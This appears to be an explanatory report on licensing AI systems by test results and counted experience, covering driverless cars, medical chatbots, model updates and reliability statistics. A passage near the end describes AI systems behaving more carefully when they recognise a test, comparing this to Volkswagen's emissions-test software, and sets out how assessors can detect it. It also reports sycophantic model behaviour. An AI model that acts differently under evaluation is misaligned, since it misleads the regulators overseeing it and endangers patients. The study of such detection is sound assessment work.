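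A system's behaviour can also change while its model stays the same. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on X for about 16 hours. xAI blamed a change in the code and instructions around the model, not the model itself. In August and September, faults in the systems running Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse. In the worst hour, one fault affected 16 per cent of requests to one model, and Anthropic's tests had missed the decline users were reporting. New tools, a different group of patients or memory can matter just as much. For example, an agent that saves notes on past cases may handle the next one differently. A licence that names only the model would therefore cover too little.

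### Hundreds of lifetimes of driving

Waymo says its software has the experience of hundreds of human lifetimes of driving, counting both real and simulated miles. An American who drives 13,500 miles a year for 60 years covers about 800,000 miles, so Waymo's driverless miles alone add up to more than 300 lifetimes.

The company argues that situations most people rarely face, such as a pedestrian appearing from behind a parked car, come up regularly in a large fleet. Developers can also use a recording of one car handling a situation badly to improve every car, whereas a person who has had a near miss can only tell other people about it. But the other cars improve only if the developers do that work.

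Three hundred people would also have driven in more varied conditions than Waymo's five mild-weather areas offer, and some would have spent decades driving on icy roads.

Copies share their faults as well as their improvements. Suppose a new drug warning is confusingly worded, and each doctor has a 1 per cent chance of misreading it. If 1,000 doctors read it independently, about ten will get it wrong, and almost certainly no more than 40. If one model with the same 1 per cent chance does the work of all 1,000 doctors, there is a 1 per cent chance that every copy gets it wrong, and otherwise none do. The expected number of mistakes is the same, but the errors happen all at once and affect every patient who takes the drug. They may also be harder to notice, because no colleague is doing something different.

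Human professionals are not fully independent of one another either, because they read the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines. Many doctors prescribed hormone therapy after menopause to prevent heart disease, until a large trial in 2002 found that it did not prevent it. Still, doctors differ in how quickly they adopt a treatment and how strictly they follow advice, whereas copies of one AI version do not differ in these ways.

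This uniformity makes copies easier to assess and repair. An authority has to examine each doctor separately, but a test of one copy applies to every other copy in the same setting. Waymo could also send its school-bus correction to more than 3,000 cars, which is much easier than retraining 3,000 people, although the first correction didn't fully work.

Deploying a new version on only a few copies at first limits the damage from a shared fault. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal method for this, confidence bootstrapping, in which safe operation at each stage supports a stronger but still cautious prediction of how long the system will run without failure.

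### How regulators and engineers treat changes

Waymo combines all its releases when it measures its effect on road safety. This is reasonable for a question about the past, and dividing the miles by version would leave smaller samples. The company notes that researchers studying automatic emergency braking also combine systems from several manufacturers. Waymo assesses the safety of the next release separately, by testing each new configuration before release.

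Waymo's fleet is now large enough for some checks on individual releases. If a version drove 25 million miles in six weeks, human drivers would have about 94 injury crashes over the same distance, enough to show clearly whether the version had lost its safety advantage over them. Human drivers would average only about 0.5 fatal crashes over that distance, so six weeks of data would show almost nothing about the version's effect on deaths.

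California treats a change of setting more strictly than a change of software. A company with a deployment permit must apply for an amendment before it moves to a new area or type of road, raises the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour, adds a vehicle model, changes its operating hours or lifts a restriction. It must submit an updated safety case and drive another 25,000 test miles, half the number required for a first permit. Heavy trucks must drive another 250,000. New software is not on the list, so a company could replace the AI model that drives the car without applying for an amendment.

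One likely reason is that companies update their software often, and waiting for approval would delay urgent repairs. The California DMV does require companies to state the software version of each test vehicle so that it can track safety risks by version, according to its *Initial Statement of Reasons*. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* says manufacturers must also keep refining the safety case throughout the system's life. The extra miles for a new area are not strong evidence in any case. By the rule of three, 25,000 miles without an injury only rule out a rate more than 30 times Waymo's human benchmark.

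The FDA can approve some changes to medical devices in advance. Under a law passed in December 2022, a company may include a predetermined change control plan in its application. In its guidance for AI software, the FDA asks companies to describe the planned changes and the methods for developing and testing them, and to assess the changes' benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. Other changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness still need a new application.

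If the FDA regulated the prescription system as a device, a plan might let the company retrain the model every three months to read new pharmacy data formats. The company would test each version on 2,000 cases its developers had never seen and release it only if it did at least as well as the current one, both overall and among patients over 80. The plan would not cover adding diabetes drugs.

The plan should also compare each version with the one the agency originally approved. A test of 2,000 cases could easily miss a 5 per cent increase in errors from one version to the next, but ten such increases in a row would raise the error rate by more than 60 per cent. Comparing each version only with the previous one would not reveal the total increase. The same risk exists in an older FDA route for new devices, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one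 already on the market.

Standards for industrial and aircraft software give less credit for past use. According to Salako and colleagues, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, quote a recommendation for the two highest safety levels: a million hours of operation, at least two years' experience with different equipment, and detailed documentation of even minor changes. A million hours without a failure gives an upper limit of three failures per million hours, but the less strict of those two levels allows less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours of continuous use. The safety analysis and documentation therefore have to supply most of the evidence.

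DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, also lets applicants use service history as evidence. They must show that someone controlled the software's versions throughout, that users reported any problems they found, that the old operating conditions resemble the new ones, and that changes along the way don't undermine the comparison.

Salako and colleagues think it is arguably too strict to count a record only if the system is identical to the one that produced it. They write that a small change can drastically reduce reliability but rarely does. This is easier to accept for conventional software, where an engineer can often see which parts a change affects. Retraining can adjust numbers throughout a neural network, so it is hard to tell in advance whether a change is small.

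### Ten thousand good cases and a new model

Suppose the prescription system has completed 10,000 renewals without a serious error when the company replaces its model. The authority wants 95 per cent confidence that serious errors occur in fewer than one renewal in 1,000. The old model met this standard, since its record gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000.

If the authority discards the old record, the new model needs about 3,000 clean renewals, each checked by a doctor. At 100 renewals a working day, that takes six weeks. A company that updates its model every month would never finish, and it would have a reason to put off repairs because each repair would erase its record.

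Keeping the whole record would let the new model start at once, but a good predecessor's record could then mask a bad model's errors. Suppose the new model makes three serious errors in its first 300 renewals. The combined record has three errors in 10,300 renewals, and even the 95 per cent upper limit is below 0.8 in 1,000, so the system still appears to meet the standard. The new model's own error rate is 1 per cent, ten times what the authority allows. *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design* (2007) describes the general problem, which is that the more data there is on the old system, the more slowly the estimate moves towards the new one's true failure rate.

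Carrying over the old estimate can mislead even if the new model is certainly better, as Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*. Suppose an assessor believed the old model had a 90 per cent chance of being practically free of errors and a 10 per cent chance of failing once in ten cases. A hundred clean cases would almost rule out the bad possibility. Now suppose an update removes most of the faults but leaves the ones that are harder to find, so that a bad model would fail only once in 100 cases. A bad model would then get through 100 cases without an error 37 per cent of the time, so after 100 clean cases the assessor should still think there is about a 4 per cent chance that the model is bad.

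Partial credit depends on how confident the authority is that the change did no harm. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, calculate how much a very long clean record for the old version can help. Let φ be the probability that the new version is no worse than the old one, however good the old one was. The authority will tolerate an error rate of p, the assessor has some prior confidence that each version meets a stricter rate, ε, and the new version has handled n cases without an error. As the old record grows, the confidence that the new version meets p approaches

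φ(1 − ε)^n / [φ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n]

When n is zero, this is simply φ. Another million clean cases from the old model would not raise it, because they provide no evidence about whether the update broke something. If p is one in 1,000 and ε is one in 10,000, reaching 95 per cent confidence takes at least this many clean cases:

| Confidence that the new model is no worse than the old one | Clean cases needed from the new model |
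|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | None |

At 50 per cent, using the old record has no advantage over starting again. The formula suits an update that repairs a known fault or adds an independent safety check, because such a change gives a specific reason to think the new version is no worse. It suits a new model less well, because companies often replace a model to make it more capable, and Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues warn that improving a car's performance doesn't necessarily improve its safety.

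The formula needs a stronger assumption than a general belief that newer models are usually better. With only that belief, a very long clean record for the old model can eventually reduce the confidence that the calculation guarantees for the new one. This can happen because the belief allows for exceptions, and the new model might be bad precisely when the old one was exceptionally good. The longer the old model runs without a failure, the more likely it is to have been exceptionally good.

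In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) make a similar calculation for an unchanged system in a new setting. Their example is a driverless car that has driven through the winter and is about to face the easier conditions of summer. They assume 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In this example, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count as much as about 120 summer ones. They leave software changes for later work.

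The prescription company can use regression tests, which check whether a new version has lost any ability the old one had, to support its claim that the new model is no worse. It can run the new model on its files of 10,000 real renewals and ask doctors to examine only the cases where the two models disagree. If the models disagree on 300 and the doctors find no serious error in the new model's answers, the new model has in effect handled all 10,000 files safely without putting any patient at risk. A new doctor would need years to work through her predecessor's cases. For software, the old cases may be more useful for testing new versions than as a measure of accumulated exposure.

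A good result from rerunning the files is weak evidence if the developers trained the new model on them. The new model may also ask a patient something that the old one never asked, and the file won't contain an answer. And as OpenAI found with flattery, a test can miss a change that nobody thought to measure. The authority would therefore want some fresh cases under a doctor's supervision. If the regression tests justified 90 per cent confidence that the new model was no worse, the formula would require at least 830 fresh cases, which would take less than two weeks instead of six.

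Small updates may need the same treatment. xAI traced Grok's antisemitic messages to a few lines of instructions.

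## Whether an AI system's test results predict its performance in the role

If the prescription company's new model passes every regression test, the company knows that the model did at least as well as the old one on those tests. Concluding that patients will be safe requires a further inference, and licensing AI on demonstrated competencies relies on that inference. It holds only if the tests fairly sample the tasks in the role, the system behaves in use as it does under test, and success on tested cases carries over to untested ones.

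Examiners make the same assumptions about people, usually without saying so, but they are harder to defend for large language models (LLMs), the text-based systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of the recent evidence concerns LLMs, and most of it comes from medicine.

### What a medical exam leaves out

Language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams, and some proposals would have AI systems sit the exams that doctors take. For a student, the same score would be good evidence that she could become a safe doctor. The exam mostly tests medical knowledge and reasoning, because that is mostly what candidates differ in. It doesn't need to test whether she can follow a conversation, notice that a patient is in pain or remember what he told her ten minutes ago, because nearly every adult can do these things and her teachers have watched her for years.

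A model's abilities do not go together the way a person's do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that most people find easy. One involves counting how many of the front coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them, and models from several companies got it wrong. Yet AI has helped produce machine-checked results on some of the hardest problems in mathematics. A person who could contribute to those results would almost certainly be able to count the mugs.

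AI performance is also uneven within medicine. *MentalHospital* (2026) tested 12 models, 14 medical trainees and 8 experts in simulated psychiatric consultations. The trainees beat the strongest specialised medical model by an average of 27 percentage points on the objective measures. But the best models were rated higher than the experts for diagnostic rigour and choice of treatment, and lower for interviewing, so the diagnostic ratings alone would have misled an assessor about the interviews.

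Researchers have also altered exam questions to see what a good score depends on. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi and colleagues (2025) took 68 multiple-choice questions and replaced the correct answer with "none of the other answers". Someone who has worked out the diagnosis should notice that it is missing. Every model scored lower. The drop ranged from about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, to about 38 for Llama 3.3. People also find "none of the other answers" harder, so some of the loss is weak evidence of how models think. DeepSeek-R1's smaller loss suggests that newer systems depend less on recognising a familiar answer.

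In *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge?*, Griot and colleagues wrote an exam about an organ that does not exist, so nobody could know the answers. Doctors scored 27 per cent, about what guessing would give, while the models averaged around 64 per cent. The models were evidently picking up clues in the wording of the questions and options, and real patients do not provide such clues.

Even an unaltered exam question leaves out much of the doctor's work, because it supplies the patient's age, relevant symptoms and test results. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the missing stage, in which what a patient says is turned into a case that someone can reason about, the "preformulation gap". The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis that doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched their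 final diagnosis. A test that begins with the finished history therefore skips the stage at which doctors make most of their diagnoses.

Some benchmarks also have wrong answers in the key. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known benchmark of expert-level questions. In 16 of them, the official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. A system would have to repeat the key's errors to score full marks. Such errors matter little when comparing two models whose scores are far apart, but they make a pass mark of 95 per cent meaningless.

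### Chatbots with members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a model's score changes when a person has to use it. The Oxford-led study recruited 1,298 British adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, terrible headache. Each participant played the patient, decided what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

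The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models or to a control group, who used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table follows the correct diagnosis from the model to the user:

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
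|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned it while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant listed it at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Some of the loss came from incomplete messages. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed, and the user supplied more later in only seven of those. The rest came from how people used the replies. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of them correct, and users were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones. The control group, which used none of the three models, had 1.76 times the model users' odds of naming a relevant condition.

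Even alone, the models were much worse at choosing the right level of care than at naming a condition, getting it right in 56.3 per cent of cases on average. Participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2 per cent, about the same as the control group. Someone deciding whether to let a chatbot direct patients to the right service should give the 56.3 per cent more weight than the models' 94.9 per cent average for naming a condition, which measures one competency but is easy to mistake for a score for the whole role.

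The usual substitutes for testing with real people didn't predict these results. Bean and colleagues picked 236 exam questions on the same conditions and found that a model could score above 80 per cent on a topic while its users scored below 20. They also replaced the participants with a second language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than people did, and different scenarios were easy for them. Their results also varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

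The participants were following a script and were not ill. A frightened person with a real headache might describe it better or worse than they did. Ten scenarios is also a small sample, given how much performance varies between cases.

### Whether newer models would do better

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models in the trial are more than two years old and far behind current ones. Nobody seems to have published a replication with newer models. The researchers expected newer models to score higher on benchmarks but were unsure whether people using them would benefit.

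Tests of more recent models without human users have had mixed results. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) gave each model 112 cases and compared its advice with the correct level of urgency. In one of the test conditions, GPT-4o got 42.0 per cent right, GPT-5 got 45.5 and GPT-5.4 got 42.9. Overall accuracy was similar across the three models, but all of them recognised each of the 28 cases in the most urgent category, which is rather reassuring. The results for ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, were worse. *CARE-Bench* (2026) reports that in an earlier study the product rated 51.6 per cent of clear emergencies as less urgent than they were, and 64.8 per cent of cases suitable for care at home as more urgent.

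*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on questions from patients with breathing problems. GPT-5.5, the newest, gave the most acceptable answers and the most consistent ones, but all three models underestimated how urgent some emergencies were.

Better systems could close part of the gap in the Oxford trial. Much of the trouble arose because the chatbots waited for users to volunteer the facts, whereas a doctor asks for them. Developers can build a system that asks for the facts, and Google has tried one with real patients.

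### Studies in working clinics

A developer's test results may not predict how well a system performs in use. For example, Epic, the largest supplier of American hospital records software, offered a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect ranking of patients by risk. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) reports an accuracy of 0.63 across more than 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. At the alert level studied, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18 per cent of all patients. Hundreds of hospitals were already using it. Epic released a rebuilt version in 2022.

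Checking a model against the records of real patients, as Wong's group did, falls between an exam and a trial. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested seven language models this way, using the records of 39,375 emergency patients at a Greek hospital. The best two agreed with the doctors' urgency ratings 61.7 per cent of the time. The doctors' ratings were quick judgements, so some disagreements may have been the doctors' mistakes, and the study can't show how many.

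The Google system, AMIE, interviews patients by text and suggests possible diagnoses. It had already matched or beaten doctors in simulated consultations with actors. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) then had it interview 100 patients of a Boston clinic in the days before their urgent care appointments (*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*). A doctor watched every conversation by video and could stop it if the patient asked or seemed to be in danger or distress.

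No doctor had to. For the 98 patients who went on to their appointments, AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the eventual one in 90 per cent of cases, and its first choice was right in 56 per cent. Independent doctors, who weren't told which plans were AMIE's, rated its plans about as safe and appropriate as those of the patients' own clinicians, but preferred the clinicians' plans on cost and practicality. The simulations had therefore predicted the system's performance with real patients fairly well, which counts against generalising from the Oxford trial to all medical chatbots.

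The clinic made the task easier, though. Its staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnancy, mental health problems and people who could type only on a phone. Two patients who had booked for other reasons had to leave the study because they wanted to discuss a pregnancy or mental health. Such patients would also use a system in ordinary use, so its assessment ought to include them.

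None of the hundred conversations was stopped, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3 per cent. The researchers also switched to a faster underlying model halfway through, so the upper limit for either version is about 6 per cent. The supervising doctors did interject without stopping the conversation. Brodeur and colleagues count three such cases, including one in which a doctor corrected AMIE for saying that a past operation was in the future. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports corrections or additions in as many as six conversations. The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it.

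Two studies at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tested a tool that reads a clinician's notes during the visit and warns of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covered about 40,000 visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, as judged by reviewers from the records.

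The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, measured patient outcomes. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without an almost identical tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 per cent of those whose clinicians did not. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and sites, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but a difference that size could easily be chance. Expert reviewers again preferred the notes and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool.

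Treatment failure is rare in primary care because most patients recover whatever the clinician does. Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. The trial could therefore have missed a small benefit, but it rules out the large one that a reader of the improved notes might have expected.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason why better notes need not mean better care. Health workers in Kano, Nigeria, examined a patient, wrote a care plan and revised it after a language model commented. A doctor examined the same patient separately and later judged the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. Other doctors judged a sample of the plans from the paperwork alone.

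The doctors who had only the paperwork preferred the revised plans, but those who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 per cent of patients, but the model's suggestions on tests and drugs were about as likely to move a plan away from the examining doctor's decision as towards it. The workers followed about a third of the suggestions and were barely better than chance at choosing the helpful ones. The advice removed some needless malaria tests but added needless tests for anaemia and urinary infections.

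The examining doctors may have been wrong in some cases, and the health workers were seeing many patients they would normally have referred. Still, this is the most direct evidence of a flaw that could affect most competency tests for language models. These models write fluent, complete and well-organised text, and an assessor who sees only the text may reward those qualities.

A doctor supervising a model may correct fewer of its errors when it cites sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians' accuracy on medical questions rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent when they used a model. When the model cited a source that seemed to support its answer, doctors who had been wrong switched to its correct answer 77 per cent of the time, up from 34 per cent without such a source. But when the model was wrong and cited such a source, doctors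 who had been right kept their answer only 35 per cent of the time, down from 92 per cent. A low rate of corrections by the supervising doctor is therefore weaker evidence of a system's accuracy if the system cites sources.

### Being right once and being right every time

Most benchmarks give a model one try at each question and report the average. In a job, the system has to get the same kind of task right repeatedly, however people phrase it. In an extreme case from the Oxford trial, two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

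Kelly and colleagues designed their benchmark to measure how consistently models answer questions. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants and had models answer each one repeatedly. The five best models got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. When they had to be right across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4. Each of the five could solve at least one question in every family, so they were able to answer that kind of question but didn't do so reliably. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the scores make models look more prone to failure on simple tasks than they are in general, and the gap between the two scores is the more useful result.

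Small failure rates build up over a day's work. If a system succeeds at each task with probability 0.98, and the tasks are independent, the chance that it gets through 50 without a failure is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

| Success rate per task | Chance of 50 successes in a row |
|---|---|
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 95% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% |

A prescription system that handled 50 renewals a day with 98 per cent accuracy would make at least one mistake on nearly two days out of three. An agent with the same accuracy per step would finish a job of 50 steps, each depending on the last, about a third of the time, unless it could notice and repair its own errors. Many agents can do that to some extent, so the calculation is a worst case for them, but not for the renewals, where each mistake reaches a different patient.

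*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) shows the same effect over only four steps. It tested 14 models in 324 simulated clinical sessions, each with four requests. Claude Opus 4.7 earned about 69 per cent of the available marks on average, but it stayed at or above 60 per cent throughout only about a quarter of the sessions. No other model did better on that measure, although one had a slightly higher average.

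Running each test case several times also shows whether a system fails consistently on certain cases or at random. Suppose two prescription systems both score 98 per cent. One always fails on the same 2 per cent of files, perhaps those with scanned handwritten notes, and the other has a 2 per cent chance of failing on any file. A test that runs each file once would not distinguish them. Running the first system twice wouldn't help, because it would fail both times, but the authority can exclude scanned notes from the licence's scope. With the second, the company can run every file twice and send it to a doctor when the two answers differ. If the errors are independent, about 4 per cent of files would go to a doctor, and both answers would be wrong on only one file in 2,500.

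### What a system can do and what it does

Psychologists distinguish maximum performance, meaning how well people do when they know someone is assessing them, from typical performance, which is how they behave day to day. The pilot in EASA's training example surely knew how to go around in time, but he waited too long. A competency test mostly measures ability, and patients also depend on the system's disposition to use that ability when nothing in the situation prompts it to.

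A system that can act safely may still fail to do so. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports another example involving ChatGPT Health. When a scenario included friends or relatives who played down the symptoms, the advice in borderline cases was far more likely to shift, usually towards less urgent care, even though the symptoms were the same. The odds ratio was 11.7, though the sample was small enough that the true figure could be anywhere from about 4 to 37. A test that left friends and relatives out of its scenarios would have missed this effect.

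Many things in the role can make a system behave differently than it did in testing. For example, a patient who has run out of tablets may insist that his doctor always renews them without a blood test, or the company, worried about the cost of referrals, may instruct the system to avoid unnecessary ones. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew was able to disagree with people, so its flattery was also a problem of disposition. Assessors can test for some of this by including such pressure in the test, for instance by having the patient ask four times.

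A harder problem arises if the system behaves differently because it takes the situation for a test. In 2015, American regulators found that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that engineers had written to recognise an official emissions test and turn the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A language model could learn a similar pattern without anyone intending it, if training rewarded careful behaviour mainly in situations that looked like tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio and colleagues, says it has become more common for models to tell test settings from real use.

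Simulated patients are easy to recognise because they spell correctly, mention every relevant symptom and stay on topic. If a system takes more care with patients it identifies as simulated, its test score will overstate how well it performs with real ones. A system could also misclassify a real patient as simulated, and might then answer carelessly on the assumption that no one would be harmed.

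To check whether a system behaves differently when tested, assessors can run the same case twice, once with an obvious sign that it is a test and once with every such sign removed. If the system refuses to renew a risky prescription 99 per cent of the time in the first version and 90 per cent in the second, the lower figure is the better guide to how it will behave in use. Equal results are less informative, because the system may have detected the test both times or neither time. The company can best disguise a test by giving the system live requests while a doctor makes the actual decisions, because nothing then distinguishes the test from the job.

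A narrow program that reads a file and outputs "renew" or "refer" has little opportunity to work out that it is being tested and behave differently. A general-purpose agent that can reason about its surroundings has more, so its test results are weaker evidence of how it will perform in the role.

### What a good competency assessment would contain

For the prescription system, the assessors would collect several months of real renewal requests, sort them by type, and draw the test cases from these rather than from a textbook. They would add cases for dangers that are rare in the record, such as pregnancy. They would also test basic abilities that nobody checks in a doctor, such as reading a blurred photograph of a pill bottle, working out whether a blood test is more than a year old, and noticing that the file belongs to a different patient with the same name.

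The system would receive the cases as patients present them, in messages typed by real people, including some who are old, confused or in a hurry. Assessors would score the result after the patient has decided what to do. Simulated patients would still be a cheap way to find faults, but a good score with them would not count as a pass. A group of doctors would handle a sample of the same cases in the same way, so that the authority could tell whether a 2 per cent error rate is higher than the rate patients face now.

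Each case would run several times in different wordings, and the report would give both the average score and the share of cases the system got right every time. The pass mark would apply separately to each serious danger. By the rule of three, establishing an upper limit of 1 per cent on the failure rate for each of twenty dangers would take 6,000 varied cases with no failures. Running each case five times would take 30,000 conversations, which is a small job for software, though the repeats would not lower the limit.

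Grading the conversations costs the most. Human graders are not fully reliable, as the airlines found with their instructors. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites research on a British clinical exam for doctors, in which differences in examiners' strictness alone changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results. Assessors of software have an advantage because they can keep every transcript and have several people grade it. A second model could do the first round of grading if doctors checked a random sample of its decisions, including the passes. For some cases, the grader should be a doctor who has also seen the patient, so that a bad answer doesn't pass because it is well written.

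The outside clinicians who wrote the cases would keep them secret, because developers who have seen a test can train a model on it, even by accident. The clinicians would also replace some cases before testing each new version.

The assessors should also forecast how often the system will make a serious error in use. The company would then run it silently on a few thousand live requests, with a doctor deciding each one, and compare its rate of serious errors with the forecast. If the assessors predicted two serious errors per 1,000 requests and the silent run produced ten per 1,000, they would have to find out what their test cases had missed before using the test on another version.

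## Permits and licensing proposals that combine tests with counted experience

California and Utah have both set conditions under which an AI system can operate without constant human supervision. California counts the miles a company's vehicles have driven in testing and asks for a safety case. Utah counts the cases doctors have reviewed and checks how often the doctors agreed with the system. Both counts are far too small to show that serious failures are rare, so they must be useful mainly for other purposes.

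### California's test miles

Under the rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and then 50,000 miles without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each stage is 500,000 miles for autonomous heavy trucks, which California kept off its roads until it approved these rules in April 2026. The company must also prepare a safety case for the vehicle's hardware, software and operations.

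By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash give an upper limit of 60 such crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 per million, so a clean record of this length only rules out crash rates more than about 16 times the human rate. Ruling out rates above the human rate would take about 800,000 clean miles.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Who has this rate | Chance of 50,000 miles without one |
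|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | Waymo's cars so far | 97% |
| 3.77 | Human drivers | 83% |
| 18.9 | A car five times as dangerous as human drivers | 39% |
| 37.7 | A car ten times as dangerous | 15% |
| 60 | A car 16 times as dangerous | 5% |

A car five times as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have a good chance of a clean record, and human drivers would fail to get one about one time in six. Combining the records from both stages doesn't help much, because the safety driver prevents some crashes in the first stage.

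Trucks need ten times as many miles as taxis, but only about three times the driving time. A truck averaging 55 miles an hour covers 500,000 miles in about 9,100 hours, while a taxi averaging 15 miles an hour in city traffic covers 50,000 in about 3,300. A higher mileage requirement for trucks makes sense because a heavy truck does more damage in a crash and a motorway mile usually contains fewer difficult situations than a city mile. Even so, 500,000 miles without an injury crash only put the upper limit on the injury crash rate at six per million miles.

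### What 50,000 miles can reveal

The test miles are much better at exposing common faults. A fault that occurs on average at least once every 17,000 miles has at least a 95 per cent chance of appearing during a 50,000-mile stage. A stage of that length should therefore catch a car that regularly freezes at roadworks or stops across a fire station's exit.

Companies must now report system failures, hard braking and immobilisations (when a driverless car gets stuck and needs help). These happen far more often than injuries. If a company's cars got stuck once every 2,000 miles, a stage would produce about 25 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly 40 per cent.

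Testing also gives the company's staff practice. Under the new rules, they must answer calls from firefighters and police within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official's message. A few real emergencies would show whether the staff can do what the safety case describes. But the mileage threshold is low for screening out weak companies, since 20 cars each driving 100 miles a day would complete a stage in 25 days.

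California used to require companies testing self-driving cars to report every disengagement, or each time the automated mode switched off. The state's DMV dropped this requirement because the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. They counted dangerous failures together with routine and precautionary takeovers, so a company with cautious test drivers could look worse than one with careless drivers. Companies now report a takeover only if it follows a malfunction or degradation that stops the system from driving reliably.

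It was right to replace the old count, but the new one may be too narrow. A car can start a badly judged turn while every component is working, and a takeover then may not qualify as a response to a system failure. Someone assessing driving competence would most want to know about takeovers of this kind.

The safety case is also a weaker test than it could be, because officials mostly judge the company's own summary of its tests. The California DMV asks for a comprehensive description of the safety case, including how the evidence supports the argument, but not for all of the evidence, which it considers too technical and voluminous. It prescribes no particular safety standard because, in its view, no single one covers automated driving. This approach is reasonable for a small agency dealing with a changing technology.

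The DMV's powers after it grants a permit may do more for safety than the initial threshold. Police can now issue a notice to the company when one of its cars breaks a traffic law, so an offence like Waymo cars passing stopped school buses could be recorded even if nobody is hit. The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather. Limiting fleet size is especially useful early on. Waymo's fleet drives 800,000 miles in about a day and a half, but a company with 20 cars would need more than a year. Until then, nobody could say with much confidence that its cars were as safe as human drivers.

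### Approval without a mileage quota

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally in the places and circumstances its maker intends. Ministers must also write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The Act requires no minimum mileage. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

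This standard is stricter than a comparison with the average driver in police records. But those records can't show how often careful and competent drivers crash, so regulators will need another way to decide what such a driver would have done.

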